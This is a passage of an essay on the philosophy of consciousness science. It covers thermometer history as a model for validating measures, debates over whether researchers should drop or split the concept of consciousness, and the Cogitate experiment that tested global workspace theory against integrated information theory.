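People then found cases in which touch contradicted itself. If someone keeps one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm bucket, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. These sensations conflict if a thing has only one temperature at a time, an assumption Chang calls the principle of single value. A thermoscope gives one reading for the bucket, so in this case it is the better guide. Although people had first trusted thermoscopes on the basis of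 touch, they could now use them to correct it.

The problem returned with numerical thermometers, because instruments filled with different liquids disagreed between the fixed points of their scales. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc and later the French physicist Victor Regnault spent years comparing thermometers with different fillings and kinds of glass. Regnault's method needed no theory of heat. He checked whether thermometers of one type still agreed when he varied details that should not matter. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass drifted apart at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed together, so he preferred air.

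Everyday knowledge could also expose an unreliable scale. In the eighteenth century, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil away mercury, by how much pieces of clay shrank. When he converted his scale to Fahrenheit, his air-furnace measured 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell didn't need a better thermometer to see that the scale was wrong. He pointed out that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, as chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew, whereas Wedgwood's figures put its melting point several times higher than red heat.

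This would have been impossible if "temperature" had meant the reading on one instrument. People used the word loosely for whatever makes things feel hot, melts silver and expands mercury, so they could correct each measure against the others. The measurement of temperature is the most successful escape from this kind of circle, and it is an argument against defining a thing by its measure.

### Does the escape work for consciousness?

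Michel thinks that awareness scales can follow the same route. He assumes that the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it, and that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. He expects both assumptions to hold in most cases, but not all.

Suppose a large picture of a squirrel appears on a screen every few seconds, for three seconds each time, and a person has to press a button whenever it appears. Nobody would seriously doubt that a high d′, meaning accurate detection, is a sign of conscious seeing here, and a much better one than how often the person blinks. People's reports of what they see can earn trust by agreeing with performance in such easy cases, as the thermoscope did by agreeing with how hot things felt to the hand. In blindsight, patients can detect things they deny seeing. Treating their performance as a sign of conscious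 seeing conflicts with the assumption that people can usually tell what they consciously see, since patients who were seeing consciously would probably know it. Reports therefore do as well as performance in easy cases and better in blindsight, so Michel concludes that researchers have a reason to prefer them. He claims only that nothing about consciousness prevents researchers from validating measures this way, not that anyone has finished doing so.

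The method has already improved one measure, post-decision wagering. Critics suspected that people are reluctant to bet on what they know because they dislike losing money more than they like winning it. Fleming and Dolan tested this in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (2010). People decided whether a masked string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50 pence on being right. The researchers used each person's accuracy to calculate the bets expected from someone who weighed gains and losses equally, and from someone who weighed losses more heavily. The real bets matched the loss-averse pattern and became more cautious as the stakes rose. Other researchers then designed versions in which nobody can lose money.

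In a well-known study, a blindsight patient called GY bet high after only 48 per cent of his correct answers, and the researchers took this as evidence that he was unaware of what he was responding to. Fleming and Dolan showed that changing the size of the wager can raise or lower this percentage, which makes it weak evidence about awareness on its own.

Irvine doubts that anyone could do the same for reports in general, because too many things influence them, including memory, mood and how people interpret the question. Michel answers that most of these errors cancel out over thousands of trials and dozens of people. Only errors that all go in the same direction need a model like Fleming and Dolan's, and many experiments don't need one even then. To find out whether magnetic stimulation of the front of the brain reduces awareness, for example, researchers can compare the same people with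 and without it, and any bias present both times will not affect the comparison.

This argument is convincing for cases that both sides would call errors. Nobody thinks that fear of losing £5 makes a person less conscious of a word. Blindsight is harder, because some researchers reject Michel's reading of it. The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that these patients have faint conscious vision that they do not acknowledge. On his view, a blindsight patient is like Ben with a very high criterion, and is mistaken in denying any conscious vision.

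Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, agrees with Michel's conclusion but argues that the comparison with thermometers does not establish it. The two hands in the bucket felt different temperatures in the same water, whereas blindsight patients consistently deny seeing. When two people disagree about their experience, both may be right, because their experiences may differ. Mckilliam also suspects that we trust performance as a sign of consciousness only because each of us has noticed, by introspection, that the two go together. If so, we need an explanation of how performance could ever overrule introspection.

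Even if performance and reports are independent, we may have no reason to trust one over the other when they conflict. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and we have nothing else to go on, we should not believe either. Sometimes we do have other evidence. People with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, and nobody believes them, because everything else they do shows that they cannot. There is no such consensus about blindsight, and researchers tend to side with whichever measure suits their theory.

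Mckilliam's remedy is to look for a common cause. Suppose one bucket feels colder than another but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The buckets could really differ, so the principle of single value does not help. But thermometers and hands agree so often that their responses must have a common cause, and if nobody can find a fault in this thermometer, the hand is most likely wrong. Researchers can do the same with consciousness by finding behaviour and brain activity that regularly go with reports, working out what underlies them all, and using that to judge cases where they disagree.

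Mckilliam applies this to mental images. People known as aphantasics say they have none, and they usually score below 20 out of 80 on a questionnaire about how vivid their images are. Psychologists used to wonder whether such people simply describe the same experience differently. But most people who imagine a green pattern, and are then shown a green pattern in one eye and a red one in the other, are more likely to see the green one first. People who report no images show almost none of this effect. They also have a weaker fear response in their skin when they read frightening stories, although their response to frightening pictures is normal. Their pupils respond to bright things they see but not to bright things they try to imagine. The evidence is mixed, since people with low scores can still take longer to mentally rotate an object the further it has to turn, as other people do. Still,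 the reports now have support that does not depend on anyone's description of their experience.

Researchers could use these tests to catch some mistakes. If someone claims vivid images but shows none of the three effects, and nobody can find a fault in the tests, the person is probably wrong. It is harder to judge someone who denies having images but shows all three effects, because that person might be wrong or might form images unconsciously. Mckilliam proposes looking for further evidence of people who form images but never experience them. Finding such people would be worthwhile, but any difference in their brains could lie in whatever makes images conscious or in whatever allows people to notice and report them, so Block's puzzle would come up again.

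Some neuroscientists hope to avoid the puzzle by not asking for reports. They may show each eye a different picture, so that the person sees first one and then the other, and use pupil size to track the switches. Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, argues that relying on reports has biased the search for the neural basis of consciousness and made the case for global workspace theory look better than it is. *Illuminating consciousness*, a review by Murray, Dzirasa and colleagues (2026), notes that experiments with reports usually link awareness to activity at the front of the brain, and experiments without them to areas at the back.

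This suggests that some of the frontal activity comes from preparing to answer, but not that all of it does. As Murray and colleagues point out, people who are not answering questions may still think about what they see. Researchers also learn what a change in pupil size means from people who have said what they were seeing, so an experiment without reports depends on earlier experiments with them, as the thermoscope once depended on touch. That is not an objection in itself, since researchers later used thermoscopes to correct judgments made by touch. But they could use pupil size to correct reports only if they had some reason, apart from the reports, to trust it in the disputed cases.

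Physicists eventually developed a theory that explains why mercury, alcohol and air expand as they do, and so why thermometers that use them disagree. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, warns that our limited access to consciousness may make it hard to choose between theories of it. Existing theories explain in different ways why blindsight patients point correctly to things they deny seeing. In some, the patients' vision is unconscious, and in others it is conscious but too faint for them to acknowledge. Both explanations fit the measurements.

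## Should science keep the concept, split it or drop it?

Researchers cannot agree which measure of consciousness to trust, and some philosophers recommend that they drop the concept. Each laboratory would then report what it had tested, such as how often people told a square from a diamond or how sure they felt, without having to decide whether those people were conscious of the shape. Others would split the concept into several better ones, and still others would keep it because they expect the measures to agree more than they now seem to.

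### Denying a thing and dropping a word

Irvine and Sprevak distinguish two views called eliminativism. Entity eliminativists deny that something exists, as Dennett did with qualia. Discourse eliminativists want scientists to stop using a concept, whether or not it refers to anything.

Neither view implies the other. Irvine and Sprevak illustrate this with an invented word, "ding dongs", for microscopic round creatures with tentacles. A biologist could believe in ding dongs but think that a research programme about them would produce nothing useful, or could disbelieve in them but find the concept useful, perhaps because it gets people to look for life at the right scale. The physicist Ernst Mach similarly denied that atoms existed but thought physicists should keep using the idea because it helped them to remember and predict results.

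The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives weeds as an example of the opposite. Weeds certainly exist, but "weed" is a poor category for botany because it cuts across the natural groups of plants and depends on what people want in their gardens.

An illusionist, who denies that phenomenal properties exist, can consistently want psychologists to keep talking about them, because people believe in them and act on the belief. A psychologist who studies children's dreams needs the words "Santa Claus" for the same reason. Someone who finds "consciousness" useless in the laboratory has no reason to doubt that toothaches hurt, or to object when novelists and doctors use the word.

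Scientists seldom abandon a concept until they have a better one, even if critics show that it is hard to check, does not generalise or causes endless disputes. Chemists gave up phlogiston when they had oxygen. To justify dropping a concept, a discourse eliminativist must therefore do more than list its faults. They must describe a replacement and show that it does better overall, counting what scientists would lose. With consciousness, that loss could be large. Irvine and Sprevak admit that people care a great deal about how their experiences feel, and that a psychology that never mentioned those feelings would seem to omit something important.

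### The behaviourists' ban

Psychologists have tried such a ban before. Around 1900 Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, trained observers to describe their own experiences in detail, hoping to make introspection as reliable as any other scientific instrument. The method ran into trouble over whether people can think without mental images. Both sides relied on introspection, one concluding that all thoughts consist of images and the other that some do not. Nobody could compare the evidence impartially, because each observer had access only to their own mind.

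Some of the observers may have had no mental images, but psychologists then had nothing like the modern test with green and red patterns to check this. By the middle of the twentieth century, most psychologists had given up on introspection and largely stopped studying experience.

John Watson argued in 1913 that psychologists should study behaviour instead of consciousness. B. F. Skinner, who became the best-known behaviourist, wrote in 1953 that the objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to explaining what people do. This made him a discourse eliminativist. He thought psychologists could do better by predicting and controlling behaviour from a person's circumstances and history, without asking what went on inside.

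The behaviourists' replacement for consciousness fell short. From the 1960s psychologists again used inner states, such as stored memories and plans, because they could not explain abilities like speech without them. They took much longer to bring back consciousness, which had no clear role in their models of how the mind processes information. The behaviourists had banned too much, but their successors did a great deal of good work without the word "consciousness". Modern discourse eliminativists would like to restore roughly that situation.

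### Irvine's argument

The most detailed modern case for dropping the word comes from Liz Irvine, Sprevak's co-author. Irvine (2011), in *Consciousness Science*, her doctoral thesis, did not begin with philosophical puzzles about feeling. She examined the field's experiments and asked whether they met the standards that other sciences set for themselves. The thesis became a book, *Consciousness as a scientific concept* (2013). The argument goes roughly like this:

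1. Researchers measure consciousness in several ways, and the measures often disagree about the same person and the same image.
2. No neutral method can settle which measure is right.
3. If researchers simply choose one, they have defined consciousness by decree and have not discovered anything about it.
4. The brain mechanisms that the various measures pick out do not form a single kind of thing.
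5. Researchers should therefore drop the word and name the particular ability they tested and the task they used.

The second step depends on a trade-off between forced-choice tests and reports. Forced-choice tests give stable results but classify blindsight patients as seeing. Reports are closer to what people mean by consciousness, but they vary with instructions, rewards and training.

Irvine gives an example from the 1940s, when psychologists flashed words at people and found that they were better at reading out neutral words than swear words. Some psychologists concluded that people perceived the swear words unconsciously and repressed them. Signal detection theorists argued instead that people saw both kinds of word equally well, but wanted to be surer before saying a swear word to an experimenter. Irvine thinks that every report involves a bias of this sort, and that training people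 to report more carefully only gives them a different one.

Brain scans cannot settle which behavioural measure of consciousness to use. To find the brain activity that goes with consciousness, researchers first choose a behavioural measure and then look for activity that accompanies it. With lenient measures such as forced choice, they find early activity in the visual areas, and with stricter ones they find later activity linked to attention. Because the result depends on the measure they chose, it gives no independent reason to prefer that measure.

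For the fourth step, Irvine borrows a test from the philosopher Carl Craver. A part of the brain belongs to the mechanism for an ability if changing either one changes the other in a fairly specific way. The ability to see motion meets this test easily. Damage to a visual area called V5 impairs it, mild electrical stimulation there shifts people's judgments about what is moving, and activity in V5 rises and falls with their reports of motion. Stimulating earlier visual areas also affects how people see shapes and colours, so those areas count as background.

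The ability to report what one sees passes Craver's test less neatly. Global workspace theorists locate the mechanism of consciousness in late activity that spreads across the front and sides of the brain, and treat early visual activity as a precondition. Irvine cites a 2009 study in which Murphey and colleagues stimulated patients' brains directly. Patients almost always detected something and described a visual sensation when the researchers stimulated early visual areas, but usually did not when they stimulated later ones. By Craver's test, the early areas are therefore part of the mechanism for reporting such sensations. Which other parts belong to it depends on what people are reporting and how, so Irvine concludes that "reportability" covers many different processes.

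A workspace theorist could answer that the early areas supply the content of an experience and the later ones make it conscious. Irvine replies that no experiment has separated these two roles, because early activity varies both with what people report and with whether they report an image at all. Her reply puts the burden of proof on the workspace theorist but doesn't show that the distinction is wrong. Stimulating an early area might produce a report only because the activity spreads to later areas, and she accepts that it does.

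Irvine's thesis and her later chapter with Sprevak differ on whether consciousness exists. In the thesis, she says scientists can describe what they study too loosely, lump different things together, or study something that does not exist, as chemists did with phlogiston. She finds the first two mistakes throughout consciousness research and takes them as evidence that consciousness does not exist either. In the chapter, she and Sprevak argue only about what is useful to scientists, and allow that consciousness may well exist. The later position is easier to defend because, by her own account, psychologists also lumped together different kinds of memory, yet people do remember things.

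### A finding in her terms

The "attentional blink" shows what her proposal would change. People watch a rapid stream of items for two targets, and often miss the second if it comes soon after the first. Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene asked people to rate on a continuous scale how visible the second target had been. Most ratings fell near the ends of the scale, "clearly seen" and "clearly absent", although people had used the middle in other tasks. Dehaene's group concluded that information enters consciousness all at once or not at all. They then looked for brain activity with the same split, and found it in late, widespread activity that included the front of the brain.

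In Irvine's terms, the finding would be roughly that, in an attentional blink task, people's ratings of how visible the second target was fall into two groups, and so does late activity in frontal and parietal areas. This leaves open whether the same holds for faint images that people attend to, or for a different rating method.

With the new version, another laboratory knows what to repeat, and a team that finds gradual ratings in a different task has not contradicted it. The new version also makes a rival explanation easier to see. Melloni and colleagues suggested that the late activity might reflect the transfer of the target into working memory, which briefly holds things in mind. Someone who has already labelled the activity "consciousness" could easily overlook this possibility. The brain wave that Dehaene's group treats as a marker of consciousness is used in other research as a marker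 of attention and memory.

But Irvine's rewritten finding no longer addresses the question that made people interested in the experiment, which is whether people who rate a target as absent failed to see it or saw it for an instant and forgot it. A description of one task also gives no reason to compare it with anaesthesia or blindsight. Researchers now study all three together because they think each involves a loss of consciousness.

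Even if researchers remove "consciousness" from their papers, they still need a related idea, such as seeing, in their instructions to participants. A participant who has to rate how visible a word was must understand that the question is about how the word looked. Irvine and Sprevak could reply that scientists would still study what people say about their experience, as something to be explained, without assuming that the reports are true. Scientists would then keep the data but give up on finding out when the reports are right.

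Hulme and colleagues (2008), whom Irvine cites with approval, divided a reporting task into processing the image, deciding whether it had appeared, and moving a hand to answer. Varying the delay before people were asked about the image separated the image from the decision, and varying which hand they used separated the decision from the movement. Activity in early visual areas tracked the image, activity in a network in the parietal and temporal lobes tracked the decision, and activity in motor areas tracked the movement. They said that which of these relates to consciousness depends on one's theory. Researchers can therefore be as precise as Irvine wants about their tasks and still ask how the results bear on consciousness.

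### Is the disagreement permanent?

Irvine's conclusion depends on the measures continuing to conflict. The philosopher Kozuch (2013) praised her book in a review but doubted that she had shown a science of consciousness to be impossible. He focused on her claim that nobody can match what people experience to a stage of processing in the brain. Irvine had argued that the visual system handles many overlapping and sometimes contradictory streams of information at once, whereas people seem to experience a single coherent scene. Kozuch replied that this shows only that much of the processing is unconscious, and that some coherent part of it could still match the experience. He also thought there must be a match somewhere, since whatever brain process underlies an experience of red presumably represents red.

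This answers that part of the argument well, but it does not help anyone choose between measures. Kozuch compared the state of the field with the last years of introspective psychology, and thought it "too soon to say" whether consciousness research would end the same way. Ten years later, McKilliam (2023), in *Mechanisms, Naturalism, and Progress in Consciousness Science*, still saw cause for concern in the lack of a clear method for reaching agreement, though not in the disagreement itself. He thinks the history of science shows how to get one.

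The history of thermometers bears on Irvine's second and third steps. Regnault had no neutral method for choosing between mercury and air thermometers, but his choice was not arbitrary, because he could check which type was more consistent. Irvine has shown that consciousness researchers have not yet found a similar way to choose. To show that they cannot find one, she would need a reason why consciousness differs from temperature. The best candidate is that researchers have nothing to check reports against when they doubt them, but this is also the most common argument for the inscrutable concept of consciousness that she rejects.

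### Looking for a cluster

In 2010, Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne suggested treating consciousness as a possible natural kind, like gold. A natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature and supports reliable predictions. Gold's colour, weight and resistance to rust go together because of its atomic structure, though none of them alone proves that something is gold. Shea and Bayne hoped that several imperfect signs of consciousness would go together in a similar way. Doctors could then use the signs that do not depend on speech to assess patients who cannot answer questions.

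Suppose researchers flash the same faint image a thousand times and record four markers after each flash: whether the person reports seeing it, bets high on their answer, remembers it a minute later, and shows a certain brain wave. Suppose each marker appears on half the trials. If the markers were independent, all four would occur together on about 62 trials (0.5⁴ × 1,000) and none on about 62 more. If they always occurred together, all four would appear on 500 trials and none on the other 500. Real data would fall in between, and the closer they came to the second pattern, the stronger the case for a common cause.

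The image has to stay the same, because a brighter one would probably raise all four markers even if nothing else connected them. Researchers would also want the markers to change together when the person is distracted or anaesthetised. The most impressive result would be finding that a new marker, which nobody had used to identify the cluster, also belonged to it.

Other results would count against consciousness being a natural kind. The markers might fall into two groups, with reports and bets in one and accurate guessing in the other. They might occur together for pictures but not for sounds or pains. Or they might occur together just as well in cases that everyone agrees are unconscious, which would suggest that they only reflect how thoroughly the brain has processed something. Shea and Bayne recognised that even a tight cluster would not prove a single underlying cause.

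Irvine accepts that there are clusters of markers, but she finds them only among experiments that use similar tasks. Attentional blink studies that look for a two-way split find one set of markers, and studies that look for the earliest difference between seen and unseen images find another. Much of the agreement within each set is guaranteed, because researchers used the behavioural marker to select the brain marker. Showing an image more briefly or masking it more heavily does affect nearly all the markers, but it also weakens the effects of images that people say they never saw.

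Shea and Bayne accepted that the everyday notion of consciousness covers several phenomena, but they thought that narrower categories such as visual experience might still form clusters, and that the evidence gave "reasons for optimism". Irvine objects that these clusters already have names, such as attention, working memory and decision-making, and that calling them "consciousness" only adds a second label. She is right about clusters that match one of those abilities. But suppose researchers found a cluster of reports, deliberate use and later memory that disappeared in dreamless sleep, under anaesthesia and in blindsight. None of those three names would describe it, and it would fit most of the examples people use to explain what they mean by consciousness.

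Block's puzzle raises a harder problem, because a cluster of markers found in people who can report what they see may include markers of reporting as well as of experience. If only some of them appear in an infant or an injured patient, researchers cannot tell from the cluster which ones indicate experience. Chemists could settle a dispute about gold by examining the atoms, but consciousness researchers would need a theory of why the markers go together, and the existing theories disagree about these same cases.

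The philosopher Dylan Ludwig makes a recent version of this criticism in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness* (2025). He argues that no feature of brains or minds is likely to be present in every conscious experience and absent from everything else. He cites Block's claim that infants experience colours without broadcasting the information or forming thoughts about their own perceptions. The evidence that they experience colours is that they habituate to a repeated one. Ludwig wants researchers to keep collecting markers, each reliable over a limited range, but to give up on a single theory of all of them. He keeps the concept of consciousness, which he thinks is clear enough to identify what researchers are studying. His counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a workspace theorist can deny that the infants are conscious of the colours. But if he is right, consciousness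 is several overlapping clusters, and researchers would have to decide whether to keep using one word for them.

### Splitting instead of dropping

Psychologists have often dealt with this problem by splitting a term. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes of a man known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could hardly form any new memories of events. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved from day to day without remembering that he had done it before. Learning a skill evidently depends on different parts of the brain from remembering an event. Psychologists now treat these as different kinds of memory, and distinguish both from working memory.

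Researchers kept the word "memory", and Irvine explains why it is still useful. All kinds of memory involve taking in information, storing it and using it later, and they are affected in similar ways by the same conditions. For example, people usually do worse on a test if they saw the material only briefly or have to wait a long time before being tested. The general term therefore supports general predictions, even though the kinds have different mechanisms.

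Attention is a more disputed concept. William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. Psychologists have since distinguished between selecting one thing among many, staying alert and resisting distraction, and some doubt that the general term is useful. In the 2011 paper *There is no such thing as attention*, Britt Anderson argued that psychologists treat attention as the cause of effects that it only describes. Bernhard Hommel and colleagues responded to James in 2019 with *No one knows what attention is*, and recommended starting from how the brain evolved to control action. Most psychologists still use the word, but they usually say which kind of attention they mean.

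Irvine compares "consciousness" with three other disputed terms. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that scientists should drop the general term "emotion" because it covers automatic reactions such as fear, more reflective states such as shame, and states that a culture has taught people to display. Edouard Machery made a similar argument about "concept". Marc Ereshefsky wanted biologists to drop "species" because they group organisms in three ways that do not always coincide. He later accepted that the word was too central to biology to remove, and that context usually makes clear which grouping a biologist means.

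Irvine thinks consciousness compares unfavourably with species. The three sorts of species are all recognisably groups of related organisms, whereas "consciousness" divides into many kinds of sensory processing, attention and decision-making that have little to do with feeling. She also thinks that dividing it simply, for example into phenomenal and access consciousness, does not help, because researchers who agree to study access consciousness still test it in incompatible ways.

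However, these pieces come from dividing consciousness according to the tests people use. Other divisions keep more of the original idea. Creature consciousness and state consciousness are both recognisably consciousness, and so are visual experience and pain. Whiteley (2022), in *Kinds and classification in consciousness science*, proposes dividing it by overall condition, or "global state", such as being awake or dreaming. She thinks the science needs an explicit natural-kind concept of consciousness and should take these states seriously as explanatory categories. She suggests that major depression may be a distinct global state, somewhat like a dream or a psychedelic state. The suggestion is speculative, but it shows that dividing a concept can suggest new research as well as remove confusion.

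Dividing consciousness by task also runs into Hempel's objection to Bridgman. If each way of asking people about an image defines a different phenomenon, a four-point visibility scale and a ten-point one measure different phenomena, and researchers cannot generalise from one to the other. Irvine avoids the worst of this by relying on broader abilities such as working memory. But psychologists also test working memory in many ways, and the tests do not always agree. If psychologists can use one term for what those tests have in common, it isn't obvious why consciousness researchers can't.

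Irvine would leave the everyday use of "conscious" unchanged. Suppose a lorry driver remembers nothing of the last hour on the road. He was conscious in the sense that he responded to the traffic, and he is not now conscious of the journey in the sense of remembering it. People switch between these senses without trouble. But many would also ask whether the driving felt like anything at the time, and neither of her two senses answers that question.

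### Calls to retire the word, and to rescue it

The most direct recent proposal to drop the word applies only to artificial intelligence. The philosopher Herman Cappelen is organising workshops on what would happen if people stopped using it in that field. *After “Consciousness”* (Cappelen, 2026) gives four reasons to try this: the concept may be defective, illusionists may be right, the word does not settle what matters morally, and good research no longer needs it. Cappelen thinks some confidence in any one of these is enough to make the experiment worthwhile. Workspace theorists could study how widely a system shares information, and their rivals could study how well it keeps track of its own states, without arguing over which of these is consciousness. Cappelen also suggests inventing new concepts for AI systems, and looking at Buddhist, Confucian and other traditions and checking whether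 their terms have the same faults.

Cappelen leaves some of the difficulties as open questions for the workshops, including what people would lose and whether "sentience" and "experience" should go too. The last question is pressing because he wants people to ask instead, among other things, whether an AI system can suffer. Suffering, as most people understand it, has to feel bad to somebody, so anyone who asks this is still asking about phenomenal consciousness, although it helps that they have said which part of it they care about.

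One of the strongest recent complaints from neuroscientists is about how researchers use the concept. In *The End of Consciousness*, Hakwan Lau writes that the field keeps confusing subjective experience, its supposed subject, with perception and thought in general. He thinks this lets people present their personal worldviews as though science supported them, and that publicity then affects funding, jobs and the judgment of journal editors. He is not optimistic that this will change. According to Neuroscience News, a team he leads has also published an analysis arguing that many widely used experiments do not clearly separate experience from general information processing.

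Lau and Irvine make almost the same criticism of the experiments but draw opposite conclusions from it. Irvine wants researchers to describe their results as findings about perception, attention and decisions, and nothing more. Lau wants them to design experiments that isolate subjective experience, so that they can keep studying it. His plan works only if such experiments are possible, in which case Irvine's would give up something valuable. Blindsight is the obvious place to look, but comparing a patient with a sighted person isolates experience only if the two are equally accurate, and researchers would still have to decide whether to believe what the patient says about their experience.

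## What are theories of consciousness trying to explain?

One scientist may want to know why people can describe some of the images that reach their eyes but not others. Another may want to know why a burnt finger hurts, when pulling the hand away without feeling pain would be enough to protect it. Either might call the answer a theory of consciousness. If two theories answer different questions, both may be right, and an experiment meant to test one against the other may not settle much.

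Rosenthal and Weisberg sort the leading scientific theories by the concept of consciousness each starts from. All these concepts are scrutable, so they allow consciousness to be explained in other terms, but they don't apply to the same states.

### Four theories and their starting points

People do not normally call anger conscious if the angry person is in no way aware of it. Rosenthal and Weisberg base what they call the reflexive concept on this observation. In this sense, a conscious state is one that somebody is aware of being in. According to higher-order theories, people are aware of a state because a second state represents them as being in it. The second state is usually unconscious, so it does not need a third to make it conscious. Suppose the visual areas of a woman's brain register a green coat, but her higher-order state represents her as seeing a blue one. On Rosenthal's own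 version of the theory, she experiences blue. Someone who thinks that the visual areas produce the experience would say that she experiences green and is mistaken about her experience.

The functional concept comes from comparing what conscious and unconscious states do. Global workspace theorists use this concept, and they call a state conscious if the brain broadcasts its information to many systems at once. Rosenthal and Weisberg describe a director who struggles to stage a difficult scene until the solution suddenly comes to her. Some part of her mind must have brought together what she knew about the scene, and workspace theorists usually attribute this kind of flexible thinking to the workspace. If the workspace did it, the thinking was conscious by their definition but unconscious by the reflexive concept, because she was not aware of it. A workspace theorist can answer that some other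 process found the solution, but that makes it less clear what people need the workspace for.

The Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme uses a neuro-sensory concept of consciousness. Signals from the eye pass forward through a series of visual areas, and later areas send signals back to earlier ones. According to his recurrent processing theory, a person sees something consciously when the right sensory areas exchange signals about it. Suppose a man deep in conversation does not notice a clock on the wall, although his visual areas are exchanging signals about it. Lamme would say the man consciously sees the clock, even if he denies it, but higher-order and workspace theorists would say he doesn't. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that the same evidence could equally show long-lasting unconscious vision, and they do not see how further evidence would settle the question.

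Integrated information theory, whose concept Rosenthal and Weisberg call information-theoretic, starts from experience and works towards the brain. Its defenders think every experience must have five features, which they call axioms. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) lists them: an experience exists for its subject, has a structure, is the specific way it is, forms a single whole and has definite borders. The theorists then ask what a physical system would need in order to have matching features. They conclude that its parts must affect one another in ways that cannot be reduced to the effects of the parts taken separately. Φ measures how irreducible these effects are.

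By this definition, a system doesn't have to do anything in particular to be conscious. A suitably connected power grid would qualify, though the other three theories give no reason to consider it conscious. The definition also suggests that psychedelic drugs should make experience poorer, because they make brain activity less integrated, but people often describe experience on these drugs as unusually rich and vivid.

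Rosenthal and Weisberg think the axioms are either so vague that every theory satisfies them, or precise but unsupported by what people find when they examine their experience. The axiom about definite borders is an example, because it rules out Schwitzgebel's borderline experiences before any research begins.

They argue that the reflexive concept stays close to how people ordinarily talk about consciousness and how psychologists test for it. That is an advantage if people's awareness of their own states is the right guide, but Lamme and Block think it misses some experiences. The argument also favours a theory that Rosenthal has defended for decades.

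Mudrik (2025) observes that many theories aim to explain what separates processes that come with an experience from those that don't, and that fewer address what makes one experience different from another. A complete account of why people see a tomato consciously might not explain why it looks red rather than green. Integrated information theorists try to explain both, since they hold that the quality of an experience corresponds to the detailed pattern of causes and effects in the system.

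### What a comparison leaves out

Baars developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious events, an approach he called the contrastive method. He concluded that conscious information is available to many parts of the mind, whereas unconscious information tends to stay within the process that handles it. Part of this conclusion followed from his method, because he counted only reportable events as conscious, and people cannot report information that is unavailable to speech.

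The choice of what to compare matters as much as the choice of measure. In this simplified example, a word flashes on a screen and the brain may do up to four things with it.

| What happens | Masked word | Ignored word | Reported word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual areas register the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visual areas exchange signals about it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The workspace broadcasts it | No | No | Yes |
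| The person prepares an answer | No | No | Yes |

Researchers find three differences when they compare the reported word with the masked one, but only two when they compare it with the ignored one, because visual areas exchange signals in response to both the reported and the ignored word. A workspace theorist can regard that exchange as preparation for consciousness, since the person did not notice the ignored word. Lamme can say that the person experienced the ignored word, so the second comparison is between two conscious events and shows only what reporting adds. To choose the right comparison, researchers must already know whether the person consciously experienced the ignored word.

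Neither comparison separates broadcasting a word from preparing to answer a question about it. Melloni and colleagues say that much of the brain activity that distinguishes seen from unseen images comes before or after the experience and is not responsible for it. Like Michel, they blame the reliance on participants' reports.

### The Cogitate experiment

Melloni and colleagues planned an experiment to avoid these problems while testing global workspace theory against integrated information theory. Their group, the Cogitate Consortium, set it up as an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views design a test together. Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, who lead work on the two theories, approved the predictions before laboratories with no commitment to either theory collected the data.

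Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or one and a half seconds. Everyone could see the pictures easily, so there was no unconscious condition. Before each block of trials, participants learned two targets to watch for, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that block, the other faces and objects were relevant to the task and the letters were not. In other blocks, this was reversed. If brain activity appeared only when a picture was relevant, the researchers could attribute it to the task, since people saw the irrelevant pictures just as clearly.

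| | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about what people see | The front of the brain as well as the sensory areas | Mainly the back of the brain |
| When the activity occurs | In a burst when the picture appears, and another when it disappears | For as long as the picture stays on the screen |
| Which areas synchronise | Frontal areas with specialised visual areas, such as the one for faces | Specialised visual areas with the earliest visual areas |

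The consortium published its results in *Nature* in April 2025. It tested 256 people, according to *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics. Some had scans that track blood flow, some had scans that record the brain's magnetic field, and others were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The combination helps because magnetic recordings show well when brain activity happens, and blood-flow scans show well where it happens.

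Each theory failed on at least one main prediction. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the picture, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation there that integrated information theorists had predicted. The front of the brain held some information about the pictures, as workspace theorists expected, but less than their theory required, and it did not show the burst of activity they had predicted when a picture disappeared. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) argue in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* that poor instruments cannot explain the missing burst, because the same frontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared and other parts of the brain responded when they disappeared.

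### Can data decide between theories with different targets?

The test was possible because both sides accepted that people experience a clear picture in front of them. Melloni and colleagues assumed that the experience lasts as long as the picture does. Integrated information theorists infer that whatever produces the experience must last as long too. Workspace theorists expect activity only when something changes. They think that while a picture stays the same, the workspace can be used for other thoughts and the brain can keep the picture in a "non-conscious silent state". If so, it is unclear whether someone who stares at a face for a second and a half experiences it the whole time, or experiences it briefly and could easily bring it back to mind. The experiment could not settle this because nobody asked people, moment by moment, whether they were still experiencing the face, and asking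 would have made them attend to it.

The failed predictions also belonged to more than one theory. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that some higher-order theorists likewise expect the front of the brain to represent what people see, and that recurrent processing theorists share the prediction about the back. The psychologist Joel Snyder made the same complaint to The New York Times (2025). A result can therefore count against the idea that the front of the brain holds the contents of experience without showing which of the theories that share it is wrong.

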